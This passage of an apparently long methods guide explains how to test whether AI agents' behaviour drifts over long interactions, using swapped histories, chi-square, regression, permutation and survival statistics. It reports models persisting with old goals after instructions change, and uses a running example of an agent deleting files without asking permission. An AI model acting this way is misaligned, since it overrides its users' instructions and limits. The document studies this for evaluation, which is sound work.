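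The 32-step history had both more tokens and more examples of the old goal than the 16-step history, so comparing the two does not separate the effect of length from that of content. An evaluator could separate these effects by having the models take over an equally long GPT-4o-mini run that had kept to its goal. If the models drifted there too, the drift in the original transcript could not fully explain their behavior.

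How much drift models inherit also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency room patients by whether they had insurance, while messages urged them to rank by medical need instead. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. The samples are small, with ten runs per experiment in the trading simulation and five in the emergency room. In addition, every takeover under pressure in the trading simulation continued the same GPT-4o-mini run.

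In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions and had the model continue from its own history. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the thinking version of Sonnet usually succeeded. These failures can't be a reaction to another model's writing. But messages in the second phase urged the agent back towards profit, so the earlier turns may not be the only cause.

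### Tasks that arrive in pieces

The experiments described so far changed an agent's actions. In a chat, the evaluator can keep the user's messages and replace only the model's replies. One study that does this builds on a task from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which compared giving a model all its instructions at once with revealing them over several turns.

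In one of their problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting may answer 3 hours, and this wrong answer is still in the context when the user gives the last fact.

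Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions of six types, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models' scores were 95.1% of those with the original wording, so splitting the text lost little information. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped even when the instructions came in only two pieces, so the effect does not require a long context.

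Most of the loss came from runs becoming less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores over ten runs. The 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled. An evaluator who ran each conversation once could easily miss this inconsistency, or mistake one bad run for typical behaviour.

In another version of the test, the user ends the sharded conversation by restating everything in one message. That message contains the same information as the single list, but it follows the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the earlier conversation and 90.9 without it, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 and 84.4. The earlier turns therefore lowered these models' scores by 14 to 18 points, although the comparison does not separate the effects of their length, the user's messages and the model's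 own replies.

### Replacing only the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the replies separately in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They recorded sharded conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

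Replacing whole replies with one word also shortens the history. To control for this, Li and colleagues took 264 of the conversations and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 with the matched length. There is no sign that length contributed to the gain, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for up to about half of it.

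These conversations each had about five replies to replace, and no reply could be longer than 1,000 tokens, so the test typically covered a few thousand tokens at most. The match was also approximate, because Li and colleagues counted strings between spaces, and one such string in code can contain many tokens.

The average gain combines large effects in opposite directions. Replacing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program were useful. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149. An evaluator who pooled cases like these could find no overall effect of content even though it strongly affected scores in individual cases.

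Li and colleagues also looked for the replies that mattered most by replacing one at a time and having the model write the later ones again. They did this in 237 conversations where the model had scored worse with the sharded instructions than with the full ones. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the score.

Chance probably inflates that figure. Each conversation had about six replies to try replacing. For tasks scored only as right or wrong, Li and colleagues had selected conversations that ended in failure, so a replacement could raise the score but never lower it. The models also gave different answers when rerun, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, only 43 had an effect in the same direction all three times. Replaying each conversation several times without edits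 would show how many failures become successes by chance.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, made a similar replacement in real conversations from WildChat. They first had a judge model look for responses in which an earlier reply had misled the responding model. In one example, a user asked for code to analyse data with a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. The judge flagged 104 of 729 responses from GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

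For the 96 flagged responses in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length. When GPT-5.2 responded again, the judge flagged none of the new responses. This is evidence that length alone did not cause the errors, but the result was partly inevitable because the judge was looking for material carried over from an earlier reply, which the replacement had removed. Scoring the overall quality of the new responses would better test whether they had improved.

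### Measuring length and content together

Length and content may also interact, each mattering more when the other is present. To measure this, an evaluator needs four versions of a history: a short and a long one with the agent's original turns, and a short and a long one with neutral turns. Suppose the agent earlier in the run deleted some files without asking. In the neutral versions, the evaluator replaces those turns with equally long ones in which the agent renames files. All four versions include the instruction to ask before deleting. The table gives invented rates at which the agent asks before the next deletion, with 200 copies of each version.

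| | Neutral turns | Original turns | Difference due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history (5 steps) | 92% | 88% | −4 points |
| Long history (500 steps) | 86% | 62% | −24 points |
| Difference due to length | −6 points | −26 points | Interaction: −20 points |

Taking the short, neutral history as the baseline, the calculation is:

length effect = 86 − 92 = −6

content effect = 88 − 92 = −4

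interaction = (62 − 86) − (88 − 92) = −20

Together these make up the 30-point difference between the short, neutral history and the long, original one. A test that used only the original turns would show a 26-point fall with depth, from 88% to 62%, but the fall is only 6 points when the earlier turns are neutral. The evaluator should report all four rates, because the average content effect of −14 points matches the effect in neither the short history nor the long one.

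The interaction could have two causes. The long history may contain forty unauthorized deletions and the short history just one, which gives the agent more examples to imitate. Or the same number of examples may influence the agent more in a long context. The evaluator can distinguish these causes by putting one such deletion in each history. If the interaction then disappears, the number of examples explains it.

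Interactions take more data to measure than single differences, because they combine the sampling error of four rates. If the copies are independent, the standard error here is

√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 200] ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −30 to −10 points. The length effect of −6 points has a standard error of 3.1 points and is not quite significant.

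### Histories the model would not have written

All these calculations assume that the model treats the rewritten turns like any others. Huang and colleagues found a case where it did not. When they replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with filler, the model accepted the filler as its own, remarked that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", called them "unrelated garbage text" and apologised. An agent that thinks it has been malfunctioning might become more cautious and ask before every deletion, which would raise the rate in the neutral column and exaggerate the effect of the original content.

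Text that a model didn't write can also make its next output less predictable. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured this as entropy, which was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. When models were asked directly whether the text had been inserted, their answers depended on a different internal mechanism, so a model that doesn't report the insertion may still behave differently.

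Matching the model's writing style helps only in part. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified a turn as foreign, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. In logs of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 was also more likely to identify a successful run as its own than a failed one. In a test like that of Sinha and colleagues, correcting the errors in a history may therefore also make it look more like the model's own work.

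An evaluator can measure the effect of editing by adding a version of the long history that rewords the original turns but keeps the deletions made without permission. If the agent asks first in 63% of these copies, compared with 62% of those with the original wording, the editing has made little difference. If it asks first in 75%, the rewording accounts for 13 of the 24 points between the original and neutral versions, and the remaining 11 points are a better estimate of the effect of the content.

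The model can also write the alternative turns itself. At each earlier deletion, the evaluator samples several replies and keeps one in which the model asks for permission and one in which it does not. Both histories then consist of the model's own words, but the method works only if the model produces both kinds of reply often enough.

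## Testing for change across repeated runs

Even if an agent's policy is stationary, the rates an evaluator measures at two depths will rarely be equal, because each comes from a limited number of runs. A statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

The classic test comes from work on Markov chains, processes that move between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived a test of whether those probabilities stay constant over time, using many repetitions of the same chain. Rodrigues de Lara, Hinde and Taconeli (2018), in *Global and local tests to assess stationarity of Markov transition models*, write the statistic as

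X² = Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ(t − 1) · [p̂ᵢⱼ(t) − p̂ᵢⱼ]² / p̂ᵢⱼ.

Here nᵢ(t − 1) is the number of chains in state i just before step t, p̂ᵢⱼ(t) is the share of them that move to state j, and p̂ᵢⱼ is that share over all steps combined. If the probabilities are constant and the counts are large, X² follows a chi-square distribution with k(k − 1)(T − 1) degrees of freedom, for k states and T steps. This is the number of extra probabilities needed to describe a chain whose probabilities change over time. Each state has k − 1 free probabilities, since its k probabilities must add up to one, and a changing chain needs a new set at each of the T − 1 steps after the first.

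To apply this to a policy, the evaluator replaces the current state with the situation summary and the next state with the agent's action. Each situation s gets its own table, with a row for each depth and a column for each action, and its own statistic

X²ₛ = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where the sum runs over the cells of the table. O is the number of times the agent took that action at that depth, and E is the number expected if the action were equally likely at every depth. With D depths and m actions, a table has (D − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. The evaluator then adds up the statistics and the degrees of freedom over all situations.

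### A worked example

The counts below match the earlier example of an agent that confirms less often after an error. Each of 400 runs supplies one observation.

| | Confirmed, early | Confirmed, late | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 162 of 180 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 0 |
| Earlier error | 10 of 20 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0 |
| All runs | 172 of 200 (86%) | 132 of 200 (66%) | 21.9 |

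In the bottom row, the agent confirmed in 304 of 400 cases, or 76%. With no change, the evaluator would expect 152 confirmations and 48 failures to confirm at each depth. All four counts are 20 away from these numbers, so

X² = 2 × 20²/152 + 2 × 20²/48 = 5.26 + 16.67 = 21.93.

A value this large on 1 degree of freedom would occur by chance about three times in a million. But the pooled rate fell only because more of the late runs contained an error. Splitting the runs by situation gives a statistic of 0 on 2 degrees of freedom, so the test shows no sign of a change in the policy.

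Now suppose the agent confirmed in only 60 of the 80 late cases with no earlier error. The rate in that situation falls from 90% to 75%, giving a chi-square of about 10.0 on 1 degree of freedom (p = 0.0016). The other situation still contributes 0, so the total is about 10.0 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.007). This time the agent's behaviour changed within a situation.

Adding up many situations can hide such a change. If the evaluator had used 20 situations and only this one had changed, the other 19 would add about 19 to the total by chance, because a chi-square statistic has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom. The total would then be about 29, which is not significant on 20 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.09). The statistic for each situation is therefore worth reporting along with the sum.

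With many situations, each table also has few observations. A common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least five in every cell. Rodrigues de Lara and colleagues point out that repeated splitting eventually makes the tables too sparse for Anderson and Goodman's test.

With very large samples, even trivial changes become statistically significant. If an agent confirmed in 90% of 100,000 early cases and 89.5% of 100,000 late ones, the test would detect the half-point difference. *Intraday Limit Order Price Change Transition Dynamics Across Market Capitalizations* (2026), a study of stock trading, therefore measures the size of a change as well as its significance. It averages the absolute differences between transition probabilities in different parts of a trading interval, and treats an average below 0.10 as practically constant. In the example with a real change, the probabilities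 of confirming and not confirming each differ by 0.15 in one situation and by 0 in the other. The average is 0.075, so the agent would pass despite the change. An evaluator should therefore also check the largest difference in any situation.

### Regression on depth

Tables work poorly when situations are numerous or when a relevant feature is continuous, such as the age of a file in days. Logistic regression handles these cases by modelling the probability p that the agent confirms:

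log(p / (1 − p)) = αₛ + β · depth + uᵣ.

The term αₛ is the baseline for situation s, and it can include continuous features. The term uᵣ allows run r to have a higher or lower overall rate of confirming than other runs. If the policy is stationary, β is zero. Otherwise, each unit of depth multiplies the odds of confirming by exp(β).

In the example with a real change, the odds with no earlier error fall by two thirds, from 9:1 (162 against 18) at the early depth to 3:1 (60 against 20) at the late one. With an earlier error, the odds are 1:1 at both depths. A model with a single β would estimate one change in odds for both situations. The evaluator can let β differ between them by adding an interaction term, which multiplies depth by an indicator of the situation.

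Regression needs fewer degrees of freedom than a full set of tables. Rodrigues de Lara and colleagues used it on the records of 111 patients. Doctors had rated each patient's breathing on a five-point scale at five visits. With five states and four transitions, Anderson and Goodman's formula gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 degrees of freedom. The regression needed 18 degrees of freedom to allow for changes over time in the general level, the effect of treatment and the influence of the previous rating. They found no significant change (test statistic 25.5 on 18 degrees of freedom, p = 0.11).

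A narrower test can also detect a change that a broad test misses. The same paper analyses injuries over several months among 124 pigs, some of which had chains and plastic containers to play with. A joint test of whether the effects of the toys and of previous injuries changed over time gave a test statistic of 10.15 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.12). Testing only the effect of the toys gave 9.44 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.009). Almost all the evidence of change concerned the toys, so including previous injuries weakened the joint test. The suggested explanation is that the pigs were still learning to play with the objects at the start and had lost interest by the end. An evaluator who suspects that an agent stops asking mostly in cases involving old files should commit to testing that specific change before seeing the results, since picking the best of several tests afterwards makes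 a chance finding more likely.

A drawback of regression is that its estimates depend on the formula. If every run at step 500 contains at least ten approvals and no run at step 5 contains any, the model will still produce an estimate of β, but that estimate rests entirely on the assumption that the log odds change linearly with the number of approvals.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example with language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The study covered 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest stretch of dialogue, for a total between 0 and 54. Because the outcome was a score, the researchers used linear regression, with a separate starting level and rate of change for each conversation.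 In the 200 conversations without any reminder of the role, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The study did not hold the conversations' content fixed, so length may not have caused this fall.

Models with terms for individual runs can be hard to fit. Several models in that study produced warnings, so Leins and colleagues refitted them with other settings and found that the main estimates were stable. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving feedback to coding models, could not fit a logistic model that allowed for differences between tasks, so it used a linear model of the probability instead. The linear model's advantage is that its coefficients are changes in percentage points, but it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

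### Several probes from one run

Forking a run produces many answers with little compute, but the forks share a history, so ten forks of one run provide less information than ten separate runs.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, recall the formula that survey statisticians use for this problem. If each run supplies n probes and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent probes by a factor of

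1 + ρ(n − 1).

For ten probes with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. Suppose the 260 observations without an earlier error came from 26 runs, with ten forks at a single depth in each. Dividing the chi-square of 10.0 by 2.8 gives 3.6, so the change is no longer significant (p = 0.06).

Each additional fork per run helps less than the one before. Forty runs with ten forks each give about as much information as 143 independent probes, and forty runs with a hundred forks each give about as much as 192. The total can't exceed 40/0.2 = 200, however many forks each run has.

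The evaluator can also estimate the effect of the shared histories directly from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which for n scores with mean s̄ is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the usual standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different scores from the same cluster, here the same run. If scores in a run tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE₀. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times SE₀ (1.34 against 0.44). On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than SE₀.

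In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured how much dependence between turns affects significance tests on conversations. The study used 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns, to test whether 66 measures of the text were associated with labels for manipulative behaviour. When the analysis treated all turns as independent, 81 associations were significant. Only 47 remained significant after allowing for dependence within conversations, a drop of 42%.

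Measures that accumulate over a conversation were affected most. For these, the average correlation between one turn and the next was 0.928. Schessl estimates the effective number of observations as

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 11,639 × 0.072/1.928 ≈ 435.

An evaluator who plots an agent's running total of unconfirmed deletions against depth would have the same problem. Counting only the new ones in each stretch of the run would largely avoid it.

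Associations that fail the correction may still be real. In a separate set of 50 conversations, 9 of 30 associations that had failed the correction appeared again, compared with 25 of 44 that had passed. The paper's claim that 42% of the findings are artefacts is therefore too strong.

### Comparing early and late probes from the same run

If every run is probed at both depths, correlation within runs can make the comparison more precise, because a run in which the agent asks unusually often raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. With m early and m late forks per run, the variance of the difference, relative to independent probes, is

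1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ − mρ₂,

where ρ₁ is the correlation between forks at the same depth and ρ₂ the correlation between forks at different depths. With five forks at each depth and both correlations at 0.2, the factor is 1 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. If forks at the same depth resemble each other more, with ρ₁ = 0.3 and ρ₂ = 0.1, it is 1.7. Schessl states that ignoring dependence always inflates significance, but in the first of these cases it would make a real change slightly harder to detect.

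Reducing each run to one number is a simple way to get the right answer in either case. *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse single-cell data, ran each model three times on each of 394 tasks, averaged the three results for each task, and treated the 394 averages as independent. For a test of depth, the evaluator can subtract each run's early rate from its late rate and analyse the differences. Suppose that 40 runs have an average difference of −12 points with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30/√40 = 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −22 to −2. This method can only use runs that reach both depths, which is a problem if many stop early.

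Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few runs. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test can be used even when counts are small. The evaluator calculates the difference between the early and late rates, then shuffles the depth labels many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. The test is valid if, under a stationary policy, each shuffled dataset would be as likely as the real one.

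Suppose an evaluator probes 40 runs at step 5 and again at step 500, using forks and holding the situation fixed. In 28 runs the agent behaves the same way both times. In 10 it asks only at step 5, and in 2 it asks only at step 500. If depth makes no difference, each of the 12 runs that changed was equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is 158/4,096, or 3.9%. The test swaps the step labels only within each run, so differences between runs cannot produce the result.

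Shuffling labels within a run is invalid if the situations differ between depths. In the worked example with errors, moving labels freely between runs with and without an error would test the pooled rate again, so the evaluator should shuffle only among probes with the same situation summary. Shuffling within a run is also invalid if the probes stay in the transcript, because the answer at step 5 may then influence the one at step 500.

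A shuffling test can also report a change that did not happen if the agent's actions depend on its previous ones. For example, an agent might repeat its previous choice 90% of the time, whether that was to ask or to delete without asking, with half of its runs starting with each choice. This policy is the same at every step, but it produces long streaks, so in a run of 20 steps the agent may mostly ask in one half and mostly delete in the other. Shuffling the steps breaks up the streaks and makes the two halves more alike. The difference between the halves varies about 2.4 times as much in the real runs as in the shuffled ones, so a test at the 5% level would wrongly report a change about 40% of the time.

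Even Schessl's paper on dependence uses this kind of shuffle. It reports 1,408 significant associations within single conversations, compared with an average of 540 after shuffling the labels inside each conversation. If the labels came in streaks, the shuffle broke up those streaks, so 540 probably underestimates how many associations would appear by chance.

Keeping each half of a run intact and swapping only the labels "early" and "late" preserves most of the streaks. Bugni, Bunting and Ura (2020), in *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples*, offer a more general solution. They study firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, and part of their hypothesis is that the firms' policy does not change over time. They allow only rearrangements that keep each sequence's first situation and the total number of times each combination of situation, action and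 next situation occurs. If the hypothesis is true, all these rearrangements are equally likely. There are too many to list, so a program moves through them in small random steps.

The method assumes that, given the current situation, an agent's action doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. For the agent that repeats itself, this holds if the summary of the situation includes its previous action. The assumption is demanding for a language model, which can respond to anything in its context. Under the hypothesis, the policy is also the same in every market, and actions always have the same chances of leading to each next situation. A rejection could therefore come from differences between runs or a change in the environment.

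In simulations where nothing differed between markets, the test gave false alarms in 3.9% to 8.0% of datasets at the 5% level, with as few as 20 markets and five periods. The false alarm rate of an older method, which relies on many periods, ranged from 0.6% to 13.5%. In the simulations with a real difference, behaviour varied between markets but not over time, so they provide no direct evidence of how well the test would detect drift.

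Chi-square tests can also account for some kinds of streaks. *Convergence diagnostics for MCMC draws of a categorical variable* (2017) extends the test to series in which each value may be a copy of an earlier one.

### Trends and sudden changes

The chi-square test for a contingency table ignores the order of the depths. A trend test is more sensitive to gradual change because it measures only a single slope, but it can miss other patterns completely. The table compares the two tests on invented results from five depths, with 200 separate runs at each.

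| How often the agent asks at the five depths | Any difference (4 degrees of freedom) | Straight-line trend (1 degree of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 88%, 86%, 84%, 82% | 6.6 (p = 0.16) | 6.6 (p = 0.01) |
| 90%, 90%, 80%, 90%, 90% | 15.2 (p = 0.004) | 0 (p = 1) |

A dip like the one in the second row might occur if a compaction removed an instruction and the user later repeated it. When the evaluator knows where a change might occur, comparing the rates just before and after that point is better than either test.

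Behaviour can also change quickly at first and slowly later. Leins and colleagues compared several shapes on the conversations without reminders: a straight line, two kinds of curve, a separate level at every checkpoint, and two straight lines that met at checkpoint 2. The two joined lines fitted best, and far better than a single line (chi-square 189 on 1 degree of freedom). The score fell by about 20 points in total, with roughly 8 in the first interval and 12 over the remaining five, or about 2.4 per interval. A single line would have understated the early decline and overstated the later one.

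A decline may also stop. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models departed from their goals in rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and found that drift levelled off. The simulated students in the study by Leins and colleagues, however, were still moving away from their role at turn 28. The two studies measured different things, and neither pattern is a safe assumption for a new agent. An evaluator can compare possible patterns of drift on one set of runs and then test the best-fitting one on another.

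A test that searches for the point of change needs to correct for that search. With 20 depths, a sudden change could fall in 19 places, and the largest of the 19 differences will often look large by chance. A permutation test can correct for this by finding the largest difference in each shuffled dataset and comparing the largest difference in the real data with those values.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for sudden and gradual changes in the best possible policy, rather than in the policy the agent follows. The test allows the behaviour in the data to vary. One application is an app that sends health tips to junior doctors, who may stop responding as they get used to the messages. The best rule for sending tips would then change even if the app kept following the same rule. On logs from the shared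 drive, the test could detect that deleting files had become more harmful, but not that the agent had stopped asking.

### Many behaviours and many depths

Comparing ten behaviours at five later depths with a baseline requires 50 tests. If the policy is stationary and the tests are independent, on average 2.5 of them will be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

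The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/50 = 0.001. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it is so strict that the 15-point fall in the worked example, with a p-value of 0.0016, would not be significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes it reports. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than k × 0.05/50. All results up to that position count as significant. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0016 and 0.003, and the rest are above 0.05. The fourth is below its threshold of 0.004, so all four pass, compared with two under Bonferroni. Neither procedure corrects for dependence within runs. All 81 of Schessl's associations passed Benjamini–Hochberg, but 34 of them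 failed the test that allowed for this dependence.

Behaviours often change together. For example, an agent that stops asking about deletions may also stop asking before sending emails. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests are correlated in this way. A permutation test can account for the correlation if the evaluator shuffles the labels for all behaviours together and records the largest of the 50 statistics each time. A statistic from the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima.

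The result can also depend on which tests the evaluator groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Leins and colleagues compared five kinds of reminder with no reminder. At the first checkpoint, before any reminder could have had an effect, one reminder group scored lower than the control group (p = 0.039 after correction for five comparisons). This difference was almost certainly due to chance, and it was no longer significant when they corrected for all 35 comparisons across the seven checkpoints.

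A single hypothesis chosen in advance, such as the one about asking before deletions at steps 5 and 500, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. For a broader search, the evaluator can use the first set of runs to find candidates and test only those on new runs. With four candidates, the Bonferroni threshold on the new runs is 0.0125 instead of 0.001.

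## Failure rates when runs end early

An evaluator who starts 200 runs to compare an agent's behaviour at steps 5 and 500 may find that only 80 reach step 500. In the others, the agent may have finished the job, used up its tokens or made a mistake that stopped the work. The 80 are rarely a random sample of the 200, since runs on hard tasks tend to end early. The agent's average behaviour may therefore differ between the two steps because the shorter runs are missing from the later group, even if the length of the interaction has no effect.

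Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people or machines last before some event, offers ways to describe data in which some runs end early, and shows how easy it is to misread them.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard at step t is the probability that a run fails at that step, given that it has not failed before:

hₜ = P(failure at step t | no failure before step t).

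A failure can be any event the evaluator chooses, such as the first deletion without permission. The survival curve gives the probability that a run gets through its first t steps without a failure:

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

To estimate the hazard at a step, the evaluator divides the number of failures at that step by the number of runs still going just before it. Multiplying the survival rates (one minus the hazard) for successive steps gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival curve. A run that stops for a reason other than failure counts until it stops and then drops out of the calculation.

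Suppose the agent deletes a file without permission during the first 50 steps in 20 of 200 runs. Of the other 180 runs, 100 finish the job at step 50 without a failure, and 16 of the remaining 80 fail in the next 50 steps. The number of failures falls from 20 to 16, but the risk doubles from 20/200 = 10% to 16/80 = 20%. The estimated chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Dividing the 164 runs without a failure by all 200 would give 82%, because it treats the runs that finished at step 50 as if the agent had worked safely for another 50 steps.

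The 72% depends on the assumption that the finished runs would have faced the same risk as the others if they had continued. An agent usually finishes easy jobs sooner, so the runs left after step 50 may be the hard ones. The estimated hazard can then rise even if no job became riskier as it went on.

If the hazard is constant and p is the chance of getting through one step, the chance of getting through t steps is

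S(t) = pᵗ.

If a run has the same probability p of getting through each step without failing, its half-life, the number of steps after which half the runs have failed, is ln 0.5 / ln p. That is 69 steps if p is 99% and 6.6 steps if p is 90%. Because the hazard is constant, a run that has already lasted 69 steps at p = 99% still has a 50% chance of lasting 69 more.

### Selection among surviving runs

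Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 10% risk. The evaluator doesn't know which tasks are which and calculates one hazard for all of them.

| Steps survived | Share of all runs still going | Share of those on high-risk tasks | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 47.0% | 12.9% | 2.2% |
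| 50 | 30.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

After 20 steps, 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% of the low-risk runs and 0.9²⁰ = 12.2% of the high-risk runs remain. Low-risk runs now make up 87.1% of the remaining runs, so the pooled hazard is 0.871 × 1% + 0.129 × 10% = 2.2%. It has fallen by more than half, although no individual run's hazard changed.

Demographers have long known about this effect. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses the falling rate at which released prisoners reoffend. The rate might fall because each person becomes less likely to reoffend over time, but it would also fall if the prisoners were a mix of two groups with different constant risks, which Vaupel and Yashin call the reformed and the incorrigible. In their example, 80% of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest has a hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75.

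Selection can even reverse the apparent direction of a change. Suppose both risks in the table double after step 20, to 2% and 20%. The pooled hazard at step 21 is then 4.3%, below the 5.5% at the start. The agent has become twice as likely to fail at each step of every task, but it would seem to have improved on a plot of the pooled hazard. Vaupel and Yashin give a similar example in which the pooled hazard drops suddenly while both groups' hazards keep rising, because the frailer group has almost died out.

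Selection also shifts the rates of behaviours that don't end a run. If the agent asks before 90% of deletions on the low-risk tasks and 50% on the high-risk ones at every depth, its overall rate still rises from 70% at the start to about 85% among runs that survive 20 steps, because most of those runs are on low-risk tasks.

To remove this effect, the evaluator can compare the late answers with early answers from the same surviving runs. Both rates would then be about 85%. The early answers should come from forks rather than from the agent's real early deletions. If deleting without asking ended a run, the agent would have asked before every early deletion in the surviving runs. The early rate would then be 100%, and any later lapse would look like a decline.

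When failure is the behaviour of interest, the evaluator can run each task many times and estimate a separate hazard for each task. Differences between tasks then can't produce a trend in the estimated hazard, but differences between runs of the same task still can. For example, an early decision may leave one run with a tidy folder structure and another with a confusing one.

### METR's time horizons and the half-life

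The problem of mixed tasks is central to a dispute about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs. It gives each agent several attempts at a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and fits the curve

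S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 12 hours when METR (2026) examined how its estimates depend on modelling choices.

The human time t isn't any of the four clocks described earlier. METR explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The data record whether an attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so reading the curve as a survival curve means assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

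Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A task might behave like this if it consists of many small subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

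If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes respectively for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Exponential curves, which have one parameter, also appeared to fit METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curves, though Ord judged this by eye and did not make a formal comparison.

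A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is an arithmetic error.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also noted that the human curve combines people of different abilities, which would make it fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person had a constant hazard. Ord added in a footnote that the curve for an AI agent could have the same problem if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

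### The case for a falling hazard

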